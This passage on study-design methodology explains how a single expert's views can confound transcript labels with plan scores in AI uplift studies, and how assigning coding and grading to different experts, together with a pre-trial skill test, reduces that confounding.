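Suppose one biologist believes that [OPTION D] can't work. She labels every episode about it a "dead end" and gives low marks to every plan that uses it. A colleague who believes it can work labels such episodes "realistic planning" and gives the plans high marks. If each handles half of the participants, dead-end labels will correlate with low scores in the combined data, but only because the experts disagree about [OPTION D].

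The PISA result doesn't have this problem, because software applied fixed rules to both the strategy and the answer. In the manipulative-AI study, coders labelled the replies, but participants rated their own beliefs. An uplift study usually needs expert judgement for both the labels and the scores, so it has to keep the two judgements separate by design.

Ideally, different experts code the transcripts and grade the plans. If a study has only two experts, one can code the transcripts of the first half of the participants and grade the plans of the second half, while the other does the reverse. That way, neither expert's opinion affects both the label and the score for the same participant. Beliefs the experts share can still create a correlation between labels and scores, as can using the same list of which options will and won't work.

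Having different experts code the transcripts and score the plans doesn't remove an overlap between the codebook and the rubric. If the rubric deducts marks for any step that can't work, a plan built on a dead end will score lower by definition, so the lower score shows nothing new about strategy. Researchers can check for a wider effect by leaving out the marks for the affected step. If participants who spent a long time on [OPTION B] also did worse on unrelated parts of the plan, they may have run out of time, or they may already have been weaker planners. A skill test before the trial would help distinguish these explanations.
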